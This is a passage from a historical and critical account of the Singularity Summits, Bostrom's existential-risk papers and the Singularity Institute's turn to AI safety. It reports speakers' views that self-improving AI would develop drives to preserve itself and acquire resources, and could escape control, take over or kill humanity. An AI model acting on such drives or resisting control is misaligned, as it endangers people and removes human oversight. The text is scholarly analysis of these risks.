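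He used such curves to predict overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, by which he mainly meant AI. He expected that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. He put the singularity at about 2045. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, explained that in Kurzweil's version people add so much computer intelligence to themselves that they become superintelligent AIs, rather than AIs taking over the world.

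The blog post *Is the singularity near?*, by someone who attended the first Summit, quotes Kurzweil's description of the singularity as a period that is "neither utopian or dystopian". He expected it to change everything people rely on to give their lives meaning, including death. Yudkowsky had used "singularitarian" for people who worked for the singularity, but Kurzweil applied it to anyone who understood the singularity and had thought about what it meant for their own life.

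Kurzweil argued that people would remain human after they outgrew biology. He described humans as the species that tries to extend its physical and mental reach beyond its present limits, and he thought this quality would survive every change of body. On this view, becoming posthuman is an expression of human nature.

Kurzweil's definition of humanity by its striving is an attractive reply to critics such as Fukuyama, but it settles too much by definition. No enhancement could make a woman less human, because wanting it would prove her humanity. A machine that kept improving itself would count as thoroughly human, whatever it did to people, while a contented farmer would hardly count. Huxley had at least said that the new possibilities should serve a fuller life for everyone. Kurzweil also hoped for longer and richer lives, but his definition requires only the striving.

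### The talks at Stanford

MIRI lists a recording of every talk given at Stanford. For most speakers, the press release gives the question they planned to address but not their answer.

Kurzweil was scheduled to ask whether the singularity would arrive gradually (a "soft takeoff") or suddenly (a "hard takeoff"), and how humans would stay in control. His book suggests that they would do so by becoming the superintelligence themselves, which would leave nobody else to control. That works only if people can upgrade themselves at least as fast as engineers can improve machines with no human part, and a brain is much harder to modify than a program.

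Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spoke next. He asked how likely it was that a vast network of superminds would eclipse or absorb us within a few decades. The blogger at *Is the singularity near?* found him as interesting as Kurzweil and thought his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion. The organisers' 2007 announcement quoted him as saying that the idea, even if it seemed wild, raised a "gigantic, swirling cloud of profound and vital questions". Both accounts are second-hand, and the organisers had a reason to pick a favourable sentence. Hofstadter seems to have been a sceptic who thought the question deserved better work. He doesn't describe a good outcome in either account.

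**Nick Bostrom** spoke about existential risks, and IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) has his words in full. He divided these risks into four kinds:

- *Bangs* are sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life. A badly programmed superintelligence could cause one.
- *Crunches* leave humanity alive but permanently unable to become posthuman.
- *Shrieks* lead to a posthuman future that is only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. For example, one uploaded person might improve himself until he ruled everyone else.
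- *Whimpers* begin with a flourishing posthuman civilisation, which then gradually loses the things people value.

The list shows that Bostrom considered a good outcome to be a varied posthuman civilisation that keeps what people value and is open to everyone. He remarked of the uploaded ruler that "it should have been all of us rather than just one." He had earlier advised exploring posthuman life in small steps, but in describing the last kind of disaster he warned that steps which each looked attractive might end in a "totally dehumanized" state.

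He did not claim to know how to prevent any of this. He wanted more research, including on Friendly AI, and warned the philanthropists in the audience that people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people offered on average $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

**Bill McKibben** appeared from Maine on a life-size three-dimensional display. The title of his talk, "Being good enough", recalls his book *Enough* (2003), which argued that limits such as a short life and the talents one is born with give human choices their meaning. A runner who finishes a marathon learns something about herself, but if her parents had bought her a champion's genes, she could never be sure how much of the result was hers. McKibben thought that rich societies already had enough wealth and technology, and could decide to stop before they redesigned their children.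 As examples of societies that had renounced a technology, he cited Ming China, which gave up its ocean-going fleets; Tokugawa Japan, which largely gave up guns; and the Amish.

These examples show that renunciation can last for centuries. But foreigners with better ships and guns eventually forced their way into both China and Japan, and the Amish live in a country with an army to protect them. Kurzweil had already replied in his own book that McKibben ignored the suffering that further technology could relieve. This reply is strong for malaria and dementia but weaker for designed children, since a healthy child does not suffer from having ordinary genes.

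McKibben and Bostrom disagreed more deeply. Bostrom's examples of a crunch included any lasting social arrangement that stops technological progress. If everyone followed McKibben's advice for ever, people might live well on Earth for a million years, but Bostrom would still call it an existential disaster. McKibben could ask whom it had harmed, since the posthumans it prevented would never have existed. Bostrom's best answer would be that the people who did exist would keep ageing and dying when they could have avoided it.

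Max More asked "Will Superintelligence come with Superwisdom?" According to the press release, this meant whether people's emotional, social and ethical intelligence, and their self-knowledge, would keep up with their growing cognitive powers. His letter to Mother Nature had listed better memory and better control of emotion side by side, as if people would gain both. He now allowed that they might gain the first without the second. On this view, a good outcome would require better character as well as higher intelligence.

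**Christine Peterson**, a co-founder of the Foresight Nanotech Institute, asked how to bring "humanity and the biosphere" safely through the singularity. No other talk title that day mentioned living things besides humans. Most of the hopes at the Summit were about minds, and a future full of happy uploaded people but no forests would satisfy many of them, though not Peterson's aim of preserving the biosphere too.

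**Eliezer Yudkowsky** spoke on "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion". *The Explosion of Intelligence* (Barry, 2007) summarises the talk and quotes part of it. Yudkowsky argued that people underrate intelligence because they compare themselves only with one another. On a scale from the simplest animals to humans and beyond, the difference between a dull person and a brilliant one is tiny, while the difference between humans and mice has transformed the planet. A mind as far above us as we are above mice might change much more. He concluded that "it is the responsibility of this generation to shape the intelligence explosion." The press release gave his aim as shaping it "for the benefit of humanity", the outcome his 2004 paper had tried to define.

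### Three schools of thought

About 600 people came to the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco for the second Summit, on 8 and 9 September 2007. By then, speakers were using "singularity" for several different ideas. Yudkowsky gave an early talk to separate them, and Corwin (2007), in *More on the Singularity Summit 2007*, remembered him begging the audience "for the love of cute kittens" to define the word whenever they used it. In a text published the same month, Yudkowsky (2007) described three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim:

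- **Accelerating change** (Kurzweil). The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.
- **Event horizon** (Vinge). The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about it, because a person would have to be as clever as such a mind to know what it would do.
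- **Intelligence explosion** (Good and Yudkowsky himself). The core claim extends Good's argument about machines to any technology that improves intelligence, such as a brain-computer interface. The strong claim is that each improvement will trigger more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the machine is vastly superhuman.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Extending today's curve of computing power to 2099 means predicting what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives, which is impossible under the strong event-horizon claim. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the strong explosion claim.

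The chain reaction depends heavily on how many further improvements each improvement leads to, which nobody at the Summit had measured. If researchers make 100 improvements and each leads on average to 1.1 more, then after fifty rounds, a single round brings almost 12,000 improvements. If each leads to only 0.9 more, the process has practically stopped by then.

The distinction also affects what anyone can say about a good future. If the strong event-horizon claim were true, Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI would be pointless, since no design could give people confidence about the result. In his chess example, a beginner cannot say where Deep Blue will move, but she can safely predict that it will win because she knows its programmers built it to win. The example suggests that people who had understood and chosen a superintelligence's goals might know something about the outcome even if they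 could not foresee its actions.

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating. Bailey reported Norvig's evidence that the world economy had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year over the past century and that life expectancy had not begun to rise faster. Kurzweil answered that his forecasts were mainly about information technology, and that economic figures don't account for improvements in quality. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, while a far more powerful iMac cost $1,149 thirty years later. This answer works for computers but doesn't address life expectancy, and longer lives were among the main things people hoped for from the singularity.

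### Machines with good values

In "The Challenge of Friendly AI", Yudkowsky asked the audience what values the ancient Greeks would have given an AI. Bailey, who reported this part of the talk, concluded that an AI with those values would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. J. Storrs Hall, an engineer and AI researcher, made a similar point with the much older Code of Hammurabi, imagining how its rules would apply to the collapse of the energy company Enron. The code punishes commercial fraud, but its example is a herdsman who lies about his sheep.

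Hall wanted AIs to have something like a conscience, which would let them extend moral rules to new cases. He also wanted their source code to be open to inspection. His friend Robin Hanson had told him that people already live with "superhuman psychopaths", namely corporations, and survive partly because outsiders audit their books. The comparison helps up to a point, but an auditor can read a company's accounts, and corporations need people to do their work, which a superintelligence might not.

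Stephen Omohundro, another computer scientist, argued that almost any self-improving AI would behave like a perfectly rational economic agent and develop four drives: to use resources efficiently, to preserve itself, to acquire more resources and to find creative ways to reach its goals. The drive to acquire resources could make such an AI a dangerous competitor. He proposed teaching AIs humanity's highest values, such as happiness, love, compassion and beauty. Yudkowsky had warned against this sort of short list in 2004, and a drive to acquire resources makes any omission from the list more serious.

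Charles Harper of the Templeton Foundation worried more about people. He argued that science creates new forms of power faster than cultures learn to use them well, which he called the dilemma of power. Bailey disagreed, because people had become richer, freer and better educated as their technology improved, and violence per person had fallen. Bailey's evidence is good for technologies that let people survive their mistakes, but a single technology that does not would be enough to support Harper's claim.

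### Hughes on waiting for the rapture

James Hughes brought his democratic transhumanism to the 2007 Summit. He opened with Bender, the rude robot from the cartoon *Futurama*, as his example of dystopia, and the sweet robot boy from the film *A.I.* as his example of utopia. After choosing them, he had realised that humans have died out by the end of *A.I.*, while in Bender's world people and robots still live together, even though robots can be awful. He did not develop the thought, but the rest of his talk suggests that he preferred Bender's world.

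In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) agreed with the singularitarians that human-level AI was likely and dangerous, but thought he differed from them in expecting it to be utterly alien. He had never felt any communication with the gecko his family had kept for ten years, although he put the DNA they shared at 60 per cent, and a machine would share none. Yudkowsky also expected most possible minds to be unlike ours, so his view was closer to Hughes's than Hughes supposed.

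Hughes's main criticism was that the movement had inherited habits of thought from millennialism, the religious expectation of a sudden perfect age. He admitted to having a utopian and an apocalyptic side himself, but thought these impulses biased people. When he asked singularitarians whether things might end in disaster, they said yes but wanted to go "full speed ahead" anyway because they believed someone would make the AI friendly. He compared their friendly AI to Jesus Christ descending with a host of angels, and mocked the idea that "three guys in their shorts" in a laboratory would solve all the world's problems.

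Yudkowsky had complained in his text on the three schools that newspaper readers dismissed the subject as "geek religion". Hughes's version of the charge is fairer because he gave a test for telling fear from superstition. He said that someone who is certain nuclear war is coming has a psychological problem, but someone who worries about it and works for arms control is being sensible. The singularitarians partly passed this test because they researched the danger, but they did much less of the public work Hughes had in mind.

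He described that work in some detail:

- Security agencies should watch for self-willed software. That week the Storm Worm, a piece of malicious software on up to two million computers, had begun attacking researchers who tried to examine it.
- People should improve their own minds, so that they could keep up with machines.
- Governments should tax the output of robots and share it, so that people who lost their jobs gained leisure and not only poverty.
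- Machine minds that could understand and obey democratic laws should have rights, including the vote.
- People should need a licence to use powers as dangerous as a car, and only accountable governments should control anything as dangerous as a bomb.

Hughes said he believed in a "good Singularity", by which he seems to have meant a democracy whose citizens include humans and machines. The danger in Yudkowsky's story about the Greeks was that a machine with fixed values might preserve slavery forever. Hughes raised the opposite danger, that a machine able to edit its values might remove its promise not to hurt anyone.

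Bailey doubted that licensing would work. By his count, governments had killed most of the 262 million people who died by violence in the twentieth century, and he did not think anyone could stop dangerous people from building AIs in secret. He preferred to support the Singularity Institute so that a friendly AI would be built first. Like the transhumanists' usual reply to Joy, this assumes that cautious developers can win the race without giving up the care that makes them preferable.

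### Goertzel's nine years

Ben Goertzel called his 2007 talk "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". He planned to put simple AIs, as pets or babies, into virtual worlds such as Second Life, where players would teach them and they would learn to live with others. Bailey asked what would happen if such a baby became superintelligent while it still had the moral stability of a teenage boy.

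In a live report from the 2009 Summit, The New Atlantis (2009) noted that Goertzel had given a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" in 2006 and now said he had seven years left. Both predictions point to 2016, which passed without a machine of general human intelligence, let alone a singularity.

Goertzel never got as much money or as many programmers as he asked for in 2009, so he could point to the condition in his title. But that condition makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, since he can always say that people did not try hard enough, and it worked better as an appeal for help. A nine-year timetable also left little time to decide what "positive" should mean.

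At the 2007 Summit, Peter Voss, who ran a company called Adaptive A.I., thought that AIs would almost certainly exist in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five. He hoped that they would end poverty in developing countries, do the work of 100,000 scientists on ageing and help people to make better moral choices. Kurzweil expected AI before 2030. By contrast, according to Corwin, Barney Pell, the head of a search company, told the audience that AI researchers generally expected to need up to a hundred years to build a machine able to do the jobs of high-school students.

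### Salamon and the low bar

Anna Salamon, a new member of the Institute's research staff, gave the first talk of the 2009 Summit in New York, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*. According to a rough live transcript, she made four claims, none of which relied on a trend in computing power.

1. *Intelligence can radically transform the world.* Things are rarely in the best possible arrangement for someone's goals, so anyone with goals has a reason to rearrange them, and a cleverer agent finds more ways of doing so. Humans started with stones and sticks and "made our way up to Starbucks", as the transcript roughly has it.
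2. *An intelligence explosion may be sudden.* Once researchers have one digital mind, they can copy it. They can also make a change to it, test the result in minutes and copy the best version onto every computer available.
3. *An uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill us and destroy practically everything we care about.* For most goals, there is some better use for our atoms than people.
4. *A controlled intelligence explosion could save us.* She thought this would be difficult but worth the attention.

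She considered several reasons why a machine with other goals might spare us, and raised an objection to each. A machine that wanted trading partners could design better ones. It might leave us alone as we leave ants alone, but people have disturbed other species more as they have learned more. It might absorb human culture, but programmers who inherit old, messy code often throw it away and start again. She also thought that intelligence would not give a machine our tastes. Curiosity, play and love, in her view, depend on how a mind is built, just as our taste for fruit and a dung beetle's taste for dung do.

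These replies are effective against the hope that any superintelligence would naturally look after us. The third claim is weaker as a forecast. Salamon pictured human minds as a dot in a vast space of possible minds, most of which would be fatal to us. But engineers try to build something useful to people rather than picking minds from that space at random, so the risk depends on how often they fail and by how much. Salamon made a similar point to support her fourth claim, when she said that engineers need to understand only the one mind they mean to build.

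Her good outcome was an AI with human values. Some people fear that such a machine would freeze them in a pleasant but lifeless state. She answered that if you would regret losing an open future, then you value one, and a machine with your values would give it to you. Her answer is true by definition, so it describes success without making it more likely. She also warned that the builders would have to get the AI right the first time.

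Yudkowsky spoke at the same Summit on "Cognitive biases and giant risks". His examples included the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more convincing when it has more details, although each added detail makes it less likely to be true. The New Atlantis (2009) called this example ridiculous, because "plausible" does not mean "probable". But in the best-known experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people which of two statements was more probable, and most chose the more detailed one.

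*Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a Foresight Institute blog post probably by J. Storrs Hall, responded to that talk and to Salamon's second one, a calculation of how much it matters to know what matters. The post did not discuss her four claims, but noted that both speakers had shown how badly humans make decisions. It recalled a lecture on battlefield robots in which the roboticist Ron Arkin argued that soldiers behave so poorly that even an error-prone machine could do better, adding, "It's a low bar." The blogger therefore thought that the Singularity Institute's researchers had made one of the best cases for building AI as fast as possible, since human-level perception and ordinary rational decision-making would already be an improvement.

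This argument supports replacing a tired official with a more consistent program, but it does not address Salamon's third claim, because she was worried about machines that make excellent decisions in pursuit of the wrong goals.

The post also criticized Salamon for leaving the AIs themselves out of her calculation. Its author reasoned that people value humans above animals for qualities such as consciousness and understanding, so future AIs with those qualities would deserve the same concern, and superintelligences might be worth more than humans. He wanted to extend Kant's rule, that we should never treat a person merely as a means, to every sentient intelligence. Bostrom had similarly asked people to widen their moral concern to new kinds of mind. Valuing superintelligences above people could easily lead to Minsky's hope that robots will inherit the Earth, but Kant's rule forbids sacrificing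 people to make room for better minds.

### Themes of the programmes

Most Summit talks were not mainly about values. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* has 127 entries for 2006 to 2011, including introductions and panels. The table below assigns each entry to one theme based only on its title.

| Theme | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
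| Values and outcomes | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| AI methods | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 29 |
| Biology | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Forecasting | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| Other | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 27 |
| All entries | 13 | 24 | 15 | 31 | 20 | 24 | 127 |

"Values and outcomes" covers titles about a danger, a moral question or what would make the future good or bad for people, and takes priority when a title also fits another theme. "AI methods" covers building, testing or using machine minds and robots, including copies of brains. "Biology" covers living bodies and brains, ageing and enhancement. "Forecasting" covers the course and speed of change, and the singularity in general. "Other" covers introductions, panels without a topic and everything else.

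By this count, values and outcomes account for 12 of the 37 entries in the first two years (about a third) and 9 of the 90 in the next four (a tenth). Biology took up half of the 2010 programme. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke that year under "AI methods". Of the 17 entries MIRI lists for 2012, only Luke Muehlhauser's "The Singularity, Promise and Peril" has a title that is clearly about good and bad outcomes.

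A talk's title is weak evidence of what the speaker said. Hughes's "Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?" is classed as forecasting, although he spent most of it on what people ought to do. Omohundro's "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence" is classed as AI methods, although he warned that such machines could compete with us. Another reader could easily put a dozen titles in different categories. Even if all twelve were later talks that moved into the values category, it would hold 21 of the 90 later talks, still a smaller share than in 2006 and 2007.

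The index also omits Yudkowsky's "Simplified Humanism and Positive Futurism", the talk whose title has most to do with humanism. It appears in *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010). Including that talk, ten talks from 2008 to 2011 were about values and outcomes, and Yudkowsky and Salamon gave five of them. In 2006, six people had spoken on such questions, and Yudkowsky was the only one of them who worked for the Institute.

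## From hastening the future to protecting it, 2000–2013

At the first Singularity Summit, Bostrom described four kinds of disaster from a paper he had drafted in 2001. In that paper and a second one two years later, he argued that anyone who hopes for a vast posthuman future should care far more about whether it arrives than about when. Over roughly the same period, the Singularity Institute stopped promising to build a superintelligence and began to study how anybody could build one safely. This was a large change for a movement whose first definition, written by More in 1990, called for speeding up the evolution of intelligent life.

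### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. For one person, a stolen car is endurable but a fatal crash is terminal. A recession and a genocide differ in the same way for a country. Damage to the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. They would either wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

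The second half of this definition depends on what one hopes for. A comfortable world that could never become posthuman qualifies. Ten years of Nazi rule over the whole world would have been horrible but would not have qualified, because humanity could have recovered.

Bostrom's examples of the four classes show what worried him at the time:

- *Bangs*, or sudden extinction. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence only fourth, after the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. His example of the fourth was a machine that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, and kills the person who asked.
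- *Crunches*, in which people survive but never become posthuman. A civilisation might collapse after using up the easily mined coal and oil that it would need to recover. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs.
- *Shrieks*, in which the posthuman world is a very narrow one. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence could impose its own values on everybody else.
- *Whimpers*, in which a posthuman civilisation slowly loses what people value. The main cause would be competition.

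To illustrate the last case, suppose two groups of uploaded minds start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends a little on music and play and grows by 9 per cent. After 500 years the first group owns nearly a hundred times as much as the second, and if nobody enforces property rights it may take what the second group has. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. It could tax the first group to keep the second competitive.

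In his subjective opinion, it was misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he thought even 1 per cent would deserve serious attention. He also thought people were badly prepared, because trial and error, which More's extropia relied on, does not work against a disaster that nobody survives.

### Maxipok and the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Extinction remains possible whatever people do, so it is always the worst result, and a follower of maximin might as well enjoy the time left.

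Maxipok ignores differences between acceptable futures. Someone who follows it must choose an 80 per cent chance of a decent future over a 79 per cent chance of a splendid one. That is sensible only if the gap between decent and splendid is small compared with the gap between decent and ruined. Bostrom's definition of an acceptable future reduces the problem by excluding "shrieks", futures that realise only a sliver of what is possible and desirable. But people then need some idea of a good future before they can apply the rule because, as Bostrom admitted, nobody can identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable.

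He doubted that governments could completely ban any technology with a large market. But he thought they could influence which inventions came first, an approach he called differential technological development. For example, he argued that researchers should speed up work on vaccines and sensors and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He also wanted international agreements and, as a last resort, the use of force against a country that refused to regulate a technology able to destroy the biosphere.

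More surprisingly, given that he put safety first, in 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies to hasten. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help with other dangers, for instance by designing defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. This argument assumes that waiting would not make superintelligence less dangerous, whereas Yudkowsky thought its builders would need time to solve a hard technical problem first.

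### How much delay is worth a percentage point

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with the cost of being late. While people remain on Earth, stars elsewhere burn without supporting anyone. He estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own:

- It contains about 10¹³ stars.
- With technology that engineers have at least outlined, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations a second.
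- Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds at any one time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or by Bostrom's rounding about 10²⁹ fewer every second. His more cautious estimate does not assume that a computer can host a person. With ten billion biological humans around each star, each second of delay still means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

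Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk matters more than colonising space quickly, even for a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce and might therefore put speed first. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically change the date of colonisation only by years or decades. He claimed that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

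He did not write out the sum, but it is short. Let *p* be the chance that people ever reach the stars, and *T* the time for which they could then use them, with the same value produced each year. The expected value is *pT*. A plan that adds one percentage point to *p* but costs *d* years is just worth it when

(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) = *pT*, so *d* = 0.01*T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01).

No probability exceeds 1, so *d* is at least a hundredth of *T*. If *T* is a billion years, *d* is at least 10 million years, or about 13 million if *p* starts at 75 per cent. By the same reasoning, a fifty-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by 1/200,000 of a percentage point.

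The result is very different for people who think we have duties only to those who exist now or will exist anyway, which Bostrom called the "person-affecting" view. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars colonised, extinction cuts about 40 years from each of six billion lives. He considered that a huge disaster, but roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. If some people alive today might live that long, which he thought at least 1 per cent likely, they have a great deal to lose both from extinction and from dying of old age before the technology arrives, so someone who holds this view has to balance safety against speed.

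Bostrom did not quantify that balance, but it can be roughly estimated from his other figures. A one-percentage-point risk of extinction for six billion people is an expected loss of 60 million lives. At 150,000 deaths a day, the figure he used in *Transhumanist Values*, 60 million people die in 400 days. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore justify delaying the technology by about thirteen months. This assumes that the technology would have saved everyone who dies during the delay, and that each of them loses as much as a victim of the disaster. If it would have saved fewer people, a longer delay is justified.

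He had seen the difficulty in 2002, when he wrote that if a good future has to include the people now alive, a perfect transition that came eighty years late might itself count as an existential disaster. He left that question open.

### What a critic can refuse

Bostrom's argument depends little on how much computing power stars could provide, because even his cautious estimate is enormous. The argument also does not require the view that only pleasure matters. He pointed out that someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty should reach the same conclusion, provided that she counts each person's good fully however many other people there are. These are familiar humanist values, so a humanist could accept the argument, though she could also reject any of several premises.

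- *Failing to create a happy person is a loss.* Many people think that we should make people happy but have no duty to make happy people. They are left with something like the thirteen months.
- *Later lives count as much as earlier ones.* Bostrom thought that his conclusion could survive some discounting of the future. At a steady 1 per cent a year, though, a percentage point of safety is worth only a year or two of delay.
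- *Waiting is safe.* If every century brings a 1 per cent chance of ruin from other causes, a century's delay cancels the percentage point that people gained by waiting.
- *People can tell what reduces the risk.* Bostrom wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of colonisation outweighs any effect on its date. But the slightest effect may be harmful, and for a large and complicated undertaking such as building AI, nobody may know which it is.
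- *A tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh a certain smaller one.* Someone who rejects this can still work to prevent extinction, but she will want evidence that her work makes a noticeable difference.

The fourth is probably the most damaging in practice. Two people can accept every number in the paper and still disagree about whether to hasten or delay superintelligence, as Bostrom's own 2002 advice shows.

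### What the Singularity Institute said it was for

The Institute's stated purposes changed over the same years. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the wording from the Institute's tax forms. Its public descriptions were bolder. Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* preserves Yudkowsky's announcement of April 2001, and the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004) quotes a later description.

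| Date | Kind of text | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Tax form | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| April 2001 | Announcement | To "directly implement the Singularity" by building the first AI beyond human level |
| April 2004 | Public description | "devoted solely to creating the Singularity" |
| 2007–2009 | Tax form | To develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, and to foster a research community |
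| 2010–2012 | Tax form | To develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" |
| 2013 | Tax form | To ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", and to build one only "as necessary" |

An early page on the Institute's website had also described its mission as bringing about the singularity sooner so that people could benefit from it sooner. Staff later told a reader that this was out of date.

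The Institute was concerned with safety from the start, as the word "Friendly" shows, but its expectations about who would build the machine changed. In 2000 it meant to build the machine itself, and by 2013 it expected to influence one that others might build. The change was gradual, since the 2001 announcement already mentioned persuading other AI projects to take up Friendly AI. In the 2013 form, the Institute also kept its old ambition in reserve, as an AI with "humane, stable goals". Yudkowsky had used the word "humane" in 2004 for what people wish they were.

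When MIRI (2013) announced its new name, it said that its mission "of course, remains the same". That is a fair claim about the years since 2011, when the Singularity Institute introduced its strategic plan with the aim of making the effects of advanced AI beneficial for society, but it is much less true of the years since 2001.

The Institute's projects are better evidence of its aims than its mission statements, which are easy to leave unrevised. According to Timelines, in July 2001 the Institute began developing Flare, a programming language for its future AI, and cancelled it in 2003. In 2008 it helped to fund OpenCog, a project to build general AI that Ben Goertzel led as the Institute's director of research. The Institute was thus still supporting an attempt to build general AI several years after Yudkowsky had warned that a careless attempt would kill everyone. Goertzel gave up his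 post in 2010, after the Institute lost interest in OpenCog. In November 2012 the Institute held the first of a series of workshops on logic, probability and reflection, and in April 2013 it announced that it would concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

### The organisations that closed, changed their names or grew

Between 2006 and 2013, the words "extropy", "transhumanist" and "singularity" disappeared from the names of the early movement's three main organisations. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006 after its board decided that it had essentially completed its mission, which must have meant spreading its ideas, since people still aged and died. The World Transhumanist Association adopted the name Humanity+ in 2008. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its Summit to Singularity University and agreed to change its own name to avoid confusion between the two.

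Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005, partly to study existential risks (Bloom, Pace and colleagues, *Existential risk*). He also co-edited a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, with chapters by Yudkowsky. The subject now had a university institute and an academic literature.

LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's plan in 2003 to attract the "extremely bright programmers" he needed with a book about rationality. He wrote much of the material as posts for *Overcoming Bias*, the blog Robin Hanson started in November 2006, and used those posts to launch LessWrong in February 2009. The Institute reported that year that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the Institute through LessWrong. Newcomers could now come across the argument about AI through essays on how to think clearly, without first taking an interest in cryonics or uploading.

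By the end of 2012, the Singularity Institute's leaders thought this recruiting had worked. The Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", because enough qualified researchers were now available to hire. The Center for Applied Rationality, which had grown out of the Institute, took over teaching rationality. By this account, the Institute sold the Summit because the conference had served its purpose. One supporter thought it had always been off-topic.

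### Money and respectability

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gives a less flattering explanation in *Effective Altruism* (2023). She argues that transhumanists reversed their optimistic message and stressed safety to gain mainstream support, while continuing to promote the same technologies. She calls this inoculation, which means admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack. She relies partly on the paper James Hughes circulated in 2002, which gave advice on winning a larger audience.

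There is good evidence that the Institute cared about appearances. In a February 2011 conversation that Open Philanthropy (2011) published online, Institute staff said that two researchers were trying to publish the group's ideas in academic outlets to "improve our prestige" and reach other intellectuals. When the Institute did market research before choosing the name MIRI, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan".

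This evidence explains the papers and the new name better than it explains the fear of AI. Hughes was writing about the safety of enhancement technologies, and he regarded the singularitarians' expectations as apocalyptic. Warning that a machine might convert the solar system into smiling faces was also unlikely to win respectability in 2004. In 2002 the Institute appealed to donors mainly by emphasizing benefits. Gleiberman herself quotes a text from that year in which it called the singularity "the most effective means we know" of turning money into good.

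The dates suggest that money was not the original cause. Yudkowsky had already changed his mind when Peter Thiel first matched donations to the Institute, up to $100,000, in the winter of 2005–06. Tyler Emerson, then the executive director, told the longevity blog Fight Aging!, which published *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, that Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him. Emerson had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the ideas helped attract the money. Money may still have helped those ideas survive when others did not.

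Gleiberman is right that the turn to safety did not end the desire for the technology. She calls effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with one's money and time, a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. That suggests concealment, but Bostrom concealed very little in these two papers. He wrote in 2002 that never developing advanced technology would itself be an existential disaster, and recommended getting superintelligence early.

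### A different political imagination

In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier compares transhumanists' libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of a posthuman future. These include revolutionary change, gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement, and preserving intelligence and civilisation by reducing existential risk. "Boundless Expansion" in her title echoes the Extropian principle that More dropped in 1998.

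Political differences between the documents support her reading. Max More relied on voluntary groups, while Bostrom turned to treaties, surveillance, force and perhaps a single world authority. Bell and Taillandier find the same division among recent transhumanists, between libertarians who reject state sovereignty and liberals who want states and markets to jointly govern technology worldwide.

This describes the change well, but it is harder to show that a new political imagination caused it. Bostrom may have come to fear global disasters first and wanted global institutions as a result. His papers fit that order better, since he presented the institutions as remedies.

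### Whether the hoped-for future was the cause

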